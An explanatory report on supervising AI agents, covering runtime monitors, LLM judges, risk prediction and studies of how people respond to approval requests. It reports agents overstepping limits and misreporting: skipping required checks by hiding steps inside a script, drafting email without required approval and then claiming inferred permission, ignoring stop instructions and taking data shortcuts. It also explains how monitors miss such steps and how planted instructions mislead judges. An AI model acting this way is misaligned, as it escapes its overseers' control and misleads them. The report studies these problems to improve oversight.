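The researchers then tried two ways of enforcing the procedures. In the first, the monitor blocked a violating call with a warning, but let it through if the agent repeated it unchanged. This raised the compliance score, which is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies, for five of the seven models. Gemma-4-31B, for example, rose from 0.789 to 0.961. The other two models, which already scored well, did slightly worse. In the second, the monitor ended the run after repeated violations of the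 same rule, and three models scored lower than they had without enforcement. According to the paper's text, this was the worst setting for four models, but its table shows three.

The tools in these tests performed arithmetic, so stopping halfway did no harm. Elkoussy and Perez warn that in real work, a stop can leave a transaction half finished. If the shop's agent cancels an order and the monitor then blocks the refund, the customer has neither the table nor the money. For linked actions like these, checking the refund before allowing the cancellation would be safer.

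#### How well trace checks work

VIGIL starts with rules written in ordinary language. It converts each tool call into a record of the action, its named values, whether it succeeded and what it returned. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafts formal rules using only the actions, names and values that appear in those records. A solver then checks whether the proposed call would break a rule and identifies the call responsible.

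On the 152 recorded runs, VIGIL caught 69 of the 72 that contained violations, a recall of 95.8%. It also flagged 8 of the 80 harmless runs, so its precision was 89.6%. However, nearly half the runs in this test contained a violation. If only 2 in 100 did, about five in six alerts would be false at the same error rates.

Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, with harmless stand-ins for outside software. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which 34 (77%) were real violations. This figure is probably a better guide to precision in practice, but it does not measure how many violations VIGIL missed.

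The misses in the 152-run test came from steps that never appeared in the trace. In one run, the agent used a script that created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file, skipping the integrity check that the rules required before deletion. The trace recorded only that the agent had run a script. The shop would have the same problem with a "process all returns" tool that issued ten refunds in one call.

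False alarms came from mistakes in translating the rules. One rule covered bulk changes to a calendar, but the model dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment. An operator who reads each rule back in plain words, as suggested above, could catch this mistake before the monitor starts running.

### Using a model as the judge

The system can give the conditions to a second language model in plain words instead of translating them into formal rules. This model, the judge, reads a record of the agent's work and decides whether the next action would break a condition. It can assess requirements that are hard to write as formal rules, such as "be polite", and may detect overreach that no rule covers.

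Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge on the same runs as VIGIL. The judge caught 48 of the 72 runs with violations (66.7%) and flagged 5 of the 80 harmless ones. On AgentDojo, the same model caught 99.0% of violations, close to VIGIL's 99.3%. A planted instruction to send money to a stranger openly conflicts with the user's request, while a missing validation step gives the judge no suspicious text to read. A judge's published error rate is therefore of little use to an operator unless the test resembles the operator's own conditions.

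Alamdari and colleagues examined the difficulty with order more closely. They asked judge models to find violations in records of simulated deliveries, cooking and science experiments. They then gave the models a correct list of what was true at each step, so that the models no longer had to recognise the events themselves. This did not reliably improve the results, which suggests that the models struggled to follow the pattern of events over time.

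In a simpler test, models read invented sequences of animals, shapes and colours and decided whether one event eventually followed another. Smaller models started to make more mistakes when about ten steps separated the events. The strongest models handled this rule well at much longer distances, but they became less accurate when the rules were more complicated or when there were more of them. Newer models may do better, but Opus 4.6 missed a third of the violating runs in the VIGIL test, which suggests the difficulty remained in 2026.

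A judge can also interfere with useful work. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, the model that failed to stop the agent from opening Sofia Li's order. DynaGuard checks an agent's output against rules in plain language. With it, an agent built on Qwen3-32B completed only 9.57% of retail tasks successfully and within the rules, compared with 25.52% with no safeguard and 53.31% with Agent-C.

#### Dividing the work between a model and a program

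TRAC uses a language model to recognise events and a program to check their order. For the rule "apologise before offering a discount", the model would decide whether each message contains an apology or a discount offer, and the program would then check which came first. In Alamdari and colleagues' tests, small models used this way found violations more reliably than the largest models acting as judges.

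TRAC's verdicts are guaranteed to be correct only if the model recognises every relevant event correctly. In the cooking and science environments, most models did so at least 98% of the time. In the delivery environment they did so only 77–79% of the time, so the program often worked from wrong facts.

A similar division can help catch false statements. Elkoussy and Perez had agents answer questions about software, and a program checked whether every name, file path and number in an answer had appeared in a tool's output. In the shop, such a check could hold a message saying "we have refunded $180" if that amount had not appeared in the payment system's output. The check is crude because a sentence can be false even when all its names and numbers are genuine. It passed 20.9% of the answers, while a model that judged whether the evidence supported every claim passed 6.4%.

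#### What the judge should read

A judge needs enough context to understand an action, but some of that context can mislead it. Li and colleagues describe how an agent focused on finishing a task could treat a check on the final file as if it also covered an earlier one. A judge that reads the agent's explanation may accept the same mistake. Instructions planted in a customer's email could also mislead the judge.

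One solution is to give the judge only the operator's instructions and the agent's tool calls. This makes the judge harder to mislead, but without the customer's email, it cannot tell whether a $180 refund is reasonable for the damage described. A program could give the judge only selected facts from the email, such as the order number and the amount requested.

The operator's instructions may be unclear. If the shop owner asks the agent to "clear out the old enquiries", a judge has to guess how old an enquiry must be and whether "clear out" means archive or delete. The judge may approve a deletion because the owner asked for something like it. More context about the agent's work would not resolve the ambiguity, because only the owner knows what she meant.

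### Predicting the agent's next steps

The methods so far apply only once the agent proposes an action. Prediction is meant to identify a dangerous situation earlier, when each action still looks harmless. Wang, Wei and colleagues give the example of a household agent that leaves a pot on the stove and goes to collect a package. The agent is allowed to leave the kitchen, but it breaks a rule if it stays away for more than ten minutes, and the risk grows while it is out.

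#### Learning from past runs

Their system, ProbGuard, first reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another. In the example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and turned the stove on next 31 times, which gives a probability of 16.85%. Together these probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. (ProbGuard can also add a small count to moves that are possible but do not appear in the recordings, so that it doesn't treat them as impossible.)

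ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a chosen threshold. In one example, the probability is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

The furniture shop could use the same method for complaints, with three states: calm, busy and late. Suppose past records show that an hour after a busy spell, the shop is calm 60% of the time, still busy 30% and late with an answer 10%. After a calm hour it is calm again 90% of the time and busy 10%. These figures are illustrative. If the shop is busy now, the chance of a late answer within two hours is 10%, plus a 30% chance of staying busy followed by a 10% chance of becoming late:

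0.10 + (0.30 × 0.10) = 0.13

If the shop is calm now, the chance of a late answer is only 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. A system that warns the owner when the chance of staying on time falls below 0.9 would therefore send a warning in the busy state but not the calm one. The prediction needs a time limit because, over an unlimited period, some answer will almost certainly be late, and the owner would get a warning whatever the agent did.

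#### Early warnings and false alarms

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested ProbGuard in seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic rule. With a threshold of 0.3, it warned of every violation and raised no false alarms on recordings of safe drives. Its average lead time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the scenarios and was less than a second in three of them.

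A threshold of 0.7 extended the longest lead time to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard then flagged all the safe drives. At 0.5, it flagged 75% of them. The absence of false alarms at 0.3 is encouraging but not conclusive, because the recordings covered only six kinds of safe situation. The driving software also combined hand-written rules with neural networks other than language models, so sixteen seconds of warning in a car is weak evidence of how early a monitor could warn that a language model agent is about to issue a bad refund.

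The household tests are closer to the subject, because the agent used a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, 40.63% of its runs were unsafe and it completed 59.38% of its tasks. The results depended on what ProbGuard did after predicting trouble:

| Response to a predicted breach | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
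| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent and let it reconsider | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at every predicted risk prevented most unsafe behaviour, but also kept it from doing most of its work. Warnings prevented less harm but let the agent complete far more tasks. The warnings went to the agent, and nobody measured how a person would respond to them.

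ProbGuard needs enough relevant history. Wang, Wei and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per scenario or task, fewer than they calculate a formal guarantee would require. For driving, estimating the risk to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 recordings. A shop with a new agent has no such history. If the shop later switches to a different model, the old recordings may no longer describe how its agent behaves.

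The choice of states can also hide important differences. The shop's "busy" state covers both an ordinary Tuesday and the first day of a sale, although complaints will probably arrive much faster during the sale. Adding more states would separate the two, but leave fewer past examples of each state.

#### Sampling what the agent might do

TRAC can predict violations without learning from past runs. Before the agent acts, TRAC generates several possible versions of the agent's next steps, checks each against the rules, and estimates the risk as the share that break a rule. If 4 of 10 versions include a refund to an unconfirmed customer, the estimated risk is 40%. Alamdari and colleagues looked three steps ahead in their tests.

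These imagined steps include no new information from outside. TRAC can predict that the agent is about to open the wrong order, but not that a customer will send an angry reply or that a payment will fail. It also needs many extra outputs from the model, since imagining ten versions of three steps takes thirty outputs before a single real action.

Alamdari and colleagues tested three ways for TRAC to respond when the estimated risk was too high. It could generate five alternatives and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations, remind the agent of the rule it seemed likely to break, or replace the action with one from a copy of the model instructed only to follow the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these reduced the violation rate, by varying amounts, without a significant loss of task performance.

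The researchers avoided the most capable models because they would have broken too few rules to test the method, so it is hard to say how much the interventions would help a strong agent that rarely makes mistakes. The interventions still suggest a useful first step for the shop. If a better alternative is available, the agent can take it without disturbing the owner, and the system can alert the owner only when the predicted risk remains high.

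### Forecasting a total

A spending cap allows much earlier warnings, because the total builds up over weeks. Suppose the shop's agent has paid out $800 by the 15th of a 30-day month. At that rate, about $53 a day, it would pass the $1,500 cap around the 28th and reach $1,600 by the end of the month.

Refunds are uneven, so individual past months give a better estimate than the average. The agent has $700 left for the second half of the month, so the monitor can count how many of the last twelve months had more than $700 of refunds after the 15th. If seven did, the estimated chance of a breach is 7 in 12, or 58%. The monitor should also add any refunds the agent has promised but not yet paid, because these are much more certain than future complaints. All these figures are illustrative.

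In the example, the breach comes on the 24th, earlier than the straight-line forecast suggested. A check on the running total catches it just before the payment, when the owner can only approve the refund, refuse it or offer less. A notice on the 15th would have given her nine days to raise the cap, ask to see smaller refunds, or find out why so many tables were arriving scratched.

Forecasting too early produces false alarms. If the agent pays one $150 refund in the first two days, the straight-line method predicts $2,250 for the month. Comparing the total with past months helps, but this comparison is less reliable when circumstances change, for example if a new courier damages a whole delivery. The exact check before each payment is still necessary because a forecast can miss a breach.

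### When the agent asks for itself

An agent can also ask the operator a question without being prompted by a monitor. This can give the longest lead time, because the agent can ask before it starts a task. If the owner writes "sort out the Hill order", a good agent might ask whether she wants to replace the table or refund it. A monitor could not raise this question from the rules alone, because they may allow both actions.

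The weakness is that the agent has to notice its own uncertainty. An agent that has misunderstood an instruction may have no doubts about it. In one case, Claude created an email draft without the approval its settings required, and later claimed to have inferred permission from the request. If that claim was accurate, Claude would have seen no reason to ask.

Clear instructions to stop do not always solve this. In one run that Li and colleagues examined, a Databricks skill included an instruction to stop immediately if a piece of software was missing or out of date. The agent checked the version, did not get the required result, and continued anyway. In the PayPal refund case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 likewise had the rule in its prompt but tried to make the payment without treating it as a problem.

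Alamdari and colleagues also suggest asking the model directly how likely it is to violate a rule. They did not use this in their intervention tests, where TRAC relied on sampled actions. Sampling has an advantage when the agent is confidently wrong. If it is going to open Mr Osei's order, for example, the sampled actions will probably show this even if the agent would report no doubts.

Agents seem to respond when a monitor points out a problem. In Elkoussy and Perez's tests, agents could force a blocked call through by repeating it, but they rarely did. So an agent that fails to ask may still accept a correction.

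An operator should welcome an agent's questions but not rely on them for any condition that matters. If the owner stops receiving questions about refunds, she cannot tell from that alone whether the agent has learned what she wants or has become confident about the wrong thing.

### When the alert comes after the action

Some monitors run alongside the agent without pausing its actions. They can use any of the methods above, but the agent may finish an action before the alert arrives. VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds to process a run, including 4.05 seconds for a language model to translate the rules. If a refund took one second and the agent did not wait, the alert would reach the owner more than three seconds after the money had gone.

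Holding the action would avoid this but add a short delay. The delay could be much shorter if the system translated the rules in advance, since VIGIL's check itself took only 0.27 seconds. ProbGuard took less than 0.05 seconds per decision in the household tests when it calculated the probabilities beforehand. Such delays hardly matter for customer messages and refunds.

A judge that reads whole conversations may take longer, and some systems review an agent's work only after it has finished. Alamdari and colleagues call this auditing, as opposed to monitoring during the run. An audit can find mistakes that live checks missed, and it can use the complete trace, including whether the agent eventually kept its promises. But by the time the audit starts, the agent may have taken dozens of actions, as agents did after many single prompts in Anthropic's coding study.

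A late alert is still useful when the operator can reverse the action or when the action is the first of many. The owner can delete a bad email draft at any time, and she may be able to cancel a discount code before the customer uses it, but she cannot take back an address once the agent has sent it. In the case of Yue's inbox, an alert after the first deletion would have been in time to save hundreds of other emails, provided she could stop the agent from her phone.

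## How well operators respond when they are asked

Even when a monitor flags a breach in time, the operator may approve it. The catch rate is the share of real breaches that operators stop when asked about them. If every flagged breach goes to the operator, the share of breaches prevented is the monitor's recall multiplied by the catch rate. In the furniture shop's illustrative month, the monitor flagged 8 of the 10 breaches. If the owner stopped half of those 8, she would prevent 4 breaches. Flagging all 10 would raise that to 5 at the same catch rate, whereas stopping all 8 that were flagged would raise it to 8.

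### An experiment with people outside the software industry

The most direct evidence on non-technical operators comes from Yan's August 2026 experiment with 113 US adults, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day in which it sorted an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up the travel plans. The agent proposed 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the person's bank transactions to help with a budget. The screen described every action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved, so participants didn't have to interpret tool calls.

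Yan compared three designs:

- approve everything: the person allowed or refused all 18 actions;
- automatic review: a language model judged the actions in advance, let 8 of them run and sent 10 to the person;
- own standing rules: the person first chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), and the system applied these rules during the day.

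Under the third design, five required actions, such as searching the inbox, belonged to none of the four kinds and ran automatically.

| | Approve everything | Automatic review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked by any means | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Catch rate (overreach people stopped when asked) | 60% | 54% | 33% |
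| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The automatic reviewer worked well, sending people all 7 overreach actions and only 3 required ones (100% recall, 70% precision). People then approved nearly half of the overreach, so the 53.9% reflects human decisions as much as the 59.6% does.

People who set their own rules blocked the least. After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap with automatic review is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The required actions nearly always went ahead under all three designs.

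#### Why people's own rules protected them so little

The 35 people in the third group set 140 rules, of which 114 were "Ask me first", 16 were "Never" and 10 were "Do it automatically". The group faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31, "Do it automatically" rules let 15 run, and "Ask me first" rules sent the other 199 to the people who had written the rules. They approved 133 of these (66.8%), and all but two people approved at least one.

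Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "Never" rule would have blocked them without stopping any useful work. Even so, 23 of the 35 people chose to be asked. That choice was reasonable, since they could not have known when they set the rule that both actions would be overreach, but it left them without a rule that blocked such actions. Before the task, people had answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone who had said the agent should never do something later received a request to do it, and they approved 24 of those requests.

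The shop owner's "ask me before any refund over $200" is this kind of rule. It guarantees that she will see each large refund, but preventing a bad one still depends on the decision she makes when the request arrives, perhaps while she is serving a customer.

#### Testing the result

The obvious objection is that people may have wanted some of the overreach. Someone who is about to fly could be glad that the agent offered to call the airport. The approval rates for each action help to test this:

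| Overreach action | Approve everything | Automatic review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
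| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Many people approved the airport lounge pass. Excluding that call raises the catch rates to 68%, 60% and 39%, but the difference between the designs remains. The objection still matters for the overall catch rate, because the pass may be a small treat that the person had not thought of, and approving it is hard to call a failure of supervision. Approvals for permanently deleting a record or reading private messages are harder to explain this way.

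The higher approval rate may also be partly because the strictest people chose "Never", which blocked actions automatically and left more lenient people to answer the requests. This cannot explain the whole difference, because even if every automatic block counts as a refusal, 60% of the overreach went ahead when people set their own rules, compared with 40% when they were asked to approve every action. Haste does not explain it either, since people took roughly 9 seconds per request under their own rules and 8 seconds when asked about every action. Yan cannot say why the approval rates differed.

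The study's design also has weaknesses. Yan is its only author and had no access to an ethics review board, although the analysis followed a plan registered in advance. Assignment was random at first, but Yan later recruited extra people for the third group alone, and they make up 19 of its 35 members. Excluding everyone recruited after that point slightly widens the gap with approving everything, to 25 points. More seriously, the agent was simulated and nobody stood to lose money. A shop owner might check more carefully when her own $240 is at stake, at least in the first week. The sessions took about eleven minutes, too short for approval fatigue to build up, so the study probably provides little evidence of how she would respond in her tenth week.

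People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable difference between them. An operator's satisfaction with an approval screen is therefore poor evidence that the screen protects them.

### One dangerous action among many harmless ones

In Yan's experiment, more than a third of the actions were overreach. Real breaches are much rarer, and an operator may approve dozens of harmless actions before a harmful one appears. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger test of that situation. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous actually ran.)

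The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a classifier that checks each action, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier let through. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

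Anthropic had an interest in this result because it published the figures while announcing that the classifier would replace manual approval as the default for most subscribers, and it benefits commercially when its agents can work longer without interruption. The design has some strengths, since an outside vendor recorded the decisions and the testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. But the announcement gives no false alarm rate for the classifier in this test, and a classifier that blocked every command would catch 100%. It also doesn't state how many of the testers, whom it calls professionals, could read the commands they approved. The testers were working on a project that was not theirs, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them.

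The fall from 17% to 5% is also uncertain. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command. Testers who click quickly get through more requests, so the people who had seen 50 may have been less careful from the start. All these problems could change the size of the effects, but they probably could not reverse a difference of 800 to 6.

#### What approval rates can show

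Anthropic also found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. Careful users could have a similarly high rate. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, someone who judged every request correctly would approve 99%. The rate is worrying only because, in the experiment, people also approved most of the commands they should have refused.

Many Claude Code users have chosen to receive fewer approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Most of these rules covered tools such as Python, which can run almost any program, so they allowed nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

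Yan's participants did the reverse and mostly asked to receive requests. The difference may come from experience rather than technical skill. Yan's participants set their rules before they had seen any requests, while Claude Code users may have answered thousands. The shop owner could well start out wanting requests, as Yan's participants did, and later switch off a safeguard that she had carefully chosen.

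Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for signs of trouble. This may work well for a developer who can tell from a stream of commands that something is wrong. A non-technical operator can stop approving steps just as easily, but can recognize far fewer of those signs.

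Anthropic's data from real work show a difference in the same direction as its experiment. Among sessions its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, as did 2.4% of those that used the classifier. A model graded the severity. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

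#### How much of this applies to the shop owner

The developer studies are indirect evidence about a non-technical operator. The testers had to recognise danger in a line of code, while she would read something like "refund $240 to Mrs Hill for a scratched table", so she should do better than their 13.6% on requests like that. But a suspicious developer can open the files and check, whereas she depends on the description being accurate and complete.

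Yan's catch rates of 33% to 60% come from people more like the non-technical operator, but they are probably higher than they would be in practice, because those people saw only a few requests, many of which overreached. Nobody seems to have measured how often a non-technical operator stops a rare breach after weeks of harmless requests. It would be unwise to plan on her stopping more than half of such breaches.

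### Confident operators who check the wrong thing

Operators cannot see some breaches in a request because the action sounds right and the fault lies in how the agent did the work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied such faults with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person used a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, where it was wrong but passed the check. The instructions included a warning that the check covered only basic functions.

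People found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. They were just as confident when they did not fix the defect as when they did. In 34 of the 43 cases where it remained, they rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the compulsory check, but often the extra steps could not have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not show this, and neither would asking the agent in general terms to check its work. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases people produced evidence like this that exposed the defect, but in 5 of those they looked at the evidence and did not notice the defect.

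The owner is better placed than many programmers to think of the refund test, because she knows that a refunded customer should owe nothing. A non-technical operator can make this kind of check if the system lets her see or try a specific case. Programming skill did help in the study. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

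#### Alertness after a mistake

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive. If it holds, operators will be least watchful after a run of good work, which is nearly always the situation with a reliable agent.

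Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, people saw how their solutions had performed, and their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They recognised the defect more often in the second half, though they did not check more often. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and the study had no comparison group without feedback.

#### Trust in the plan, the summary and the test

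*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve of them, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put most of their effort into instructing it and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the result afterwards.

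Developers took shortcuts when they reviewed the agent's work. They assumed that it had followed its plan, took a passed test as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. When they worked with unfamiliar technology, they tended to trust the agent. One released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit". Others read and understood every line when the work was part of an important system. The interviews show which habits exist, but not how many mistakes these habits let through.

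A non-technical operator is always working with unfamiliar technology. She cannot do a full review, so she depends instead on the plan, the summary and the outcome, which can all look right when the work is wrong. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an example from a biology laboratory that was testing agents. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used the data from only one fly. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and only a review of the steps exposed the shortcut.

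Operators can rarely read every step. Passi and Singh cite a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The biologists used a more practical check for another task, sorting a fly's leg movements. The lead researcher looked at a simple graph of the left and right front legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines did not alternate, he knew that something had gone wrong earlier. The shop owner could use a similar check from her own trade, such as comparing the number of refunds for damage with the number of damaged items returned.

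The graph could not reveal every error. If two programs counted video frames differently, every label could be off by one frame and the picture would still look plausible. Passi and Singh conclude that operators can step in effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can see what matters in its work and have real control over it. Summer Yue could see what her agent was doing wrong, but she could not control it from her phone.

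### Older evidence from browsers and hospitals

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed over 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked past 70% of the warnings about a website's security certificate, and Firefox users clicked past 33%. For warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, they clicked past about a quarter in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox.

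People therefore do not ignore all warnings equally. Certificate warnings often come from harmless sites that are set up incorrectly, so people learn to disregard them. The differences between the browsers also suggest that design matters, although the two had different users. Some of the decline in attention seems to be involuntary. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson et al., 2015) reports brain scans of people looking at repeated warnings, in which activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply by the second viewing.

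Hospital software that warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies has a similar record. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts in the studies it reviewed. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) classed about half of the overrides it examined as appropriate. But the number of alerts also affects how doctors respond. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that they became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit.

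These findings apply only partly to agents. Repetition reduces attention in very different settings, even among highly trained people, so it will probably affect the shop owner too, and training probably won't prevent it. The exact percentages do not carry over, because a browser or drug warning concerns something the person has already decided to do, while an agent's request concerns something the agent proposes to do. Operators could find it easier to refuse an agent, since they have less invested in the action, but Yan's participants still approved many actions they had never requested.

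### Remedies and their costs

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects many proposals for helping people supervise agents. It is a position paper that draws on older research and contains no new measurements, so its proposals are best judged against the experiments above.

#### Fewer requests

Cutting the number of requests, the most common suggestion, did not help by itself in Yan's experiment. Both designs with fewer requests had lower catch rates than the design with 18, and letting operators set their own rules did not reliably save time once setup was included. But 18 requests are too few to wear anyone out. The decline after 50 requests in Anthropic's test, and with each extra reminder in Ancker's, suggests that fewer requests would help over longer periods.

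The browser figures suggest that the choice of requests matters as well as their number. People pay more attention to a warning that is usually true. Of the shop owner's 32 illustrative alerts a month, 24 were false. Removing 16 of the false ones would raise the precision from 25% to 50% and halve the number she has to read. Removing alerts at random would leave the precision at 25% and hide some real breaches from her.

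#### Review of whole plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval and 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. People evidently engage more with a plan, which comes at the start, when they are thinking about the task, and describes the work as a whole. The 39% does not measure how well they spot danger, though, because someone may reject a plan to get a different layout or a cheaper method.

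Plans also suit a non-technical operator because they describe what the agent will do, which she can judge. If the agent proposes to refund three customers $180 each for scratched tables, she sees the $540 total at once, while three separate requests might each look harmless. However, Dhanorkar and colleagues found that people take the shortcut of assuming the agent did what the plan said. The software therefore needs to hold the agent to the approved plan, so that a fourth refund requires a new decision from her.

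Batch review applies the same idea after the agent completes a unit of work, when the operator examines the changes together. The owner could look through ten draft refunds each evening and would probably notice two on the same order. This works only if the actions can wait, and some customers would get their money later.

#### Deliberate friction

Friction makes the operator think before an action can go ahead. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't influence their view. The system might show the owner a photograph of the damaged table and ask what refund she would offer, and only then reveal that the agent proposes $600. Another suggestion is to ask what assumption an approval depends on. The owner might then realise she is assuming that the customer has returned the table.

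A compulsory delay, such as a ten-second countdown, is a weaker form of friction because it gives the operator nothing new to think about. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but this does not show that extra time leads to success, because the repair itself may have taken the extra time.

Friction would bother the owner immediately. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and the Claude Code figures show how users respond to checks that annoy them. Friction is therefore best kept for a few decisions with serious consequences. If every $20 refund came with a question about assumptions, the owner would soon answer without thinking, or turn the questions off.

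#### Changes to the reviewer's role

Other proposals change who reviews and under what conditions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between reviewers, and keeping the decision away from anyone who gains from approving. They also want reviewers to do some of the underlying work themselves, because people who only supervise may lose the skill to judge it. An owner who has not handled a complaint in a year may no longer know what a fair refund is. Answering a few complaints herself each week would take little time.

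A clinic with several staff could rotate the reviewing. Someone who runs a shop alone can't, but she can choose when to review, and if she has an employee, she could let them decide on ordinary refunds, with the authority to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time per decision while approving just as much, or planting known errors to see who catches them. They warn that an employer could use such records to judge staff, but this isn't a problem for an owner who looks only at her own record.

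Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that people act on search results themselves, whereas users of an agent are expected to authorise actions that the agent takes. The experiments give only limited support to the idea that people will adapt. Developers change how they supervise as they gain experience, but in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, familiarity with agents did not help anyone find a silent defect.

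Passi and Singh argue that the operator should not carry the whole burden. They say the companies that build agents should make the work easier to inspect and control, and the organisations that deploy them should give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. In a small shop, the owner is both deployer and reviewer, so she must rely on the builder for most of what she cannot do herself. For example, she can set aside twenty minutes each evening to review refunds, but only the builder can make sure that the list she reads is complete.

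## Choosing whether to proceed, notify, ask or stop

Every request takes some of the operator's attention, and she will approve some breaches anyway. An agent should therefore ask only when the request is likely to prevent enough harm to justify the interruption. That depends on how often the monitor is right, how well she responds and how much she could lose.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a larger furniture business has agents that take 2,000 actions a week, 10 of which would be breaches. Its monitor has a recall of 90%, so it flags 9 of the 10. The number of false alerts depends on how many of the 1,990 harmless actions it also flags (all figures are illustrative):

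| False alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | about 99 | about 108 | 8% |
| 1% | 9 | about 20 | about 29 | 31% |
| 0.4% | 9 | about 8 | about 17 | 53% |

At a 5% false alarm rate, close to ShieldAgent's, the operator reads about a dozen alerts for each real one. Raising recall to 100% would add one real alert a week, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.4% would remove more than 90 false ones.

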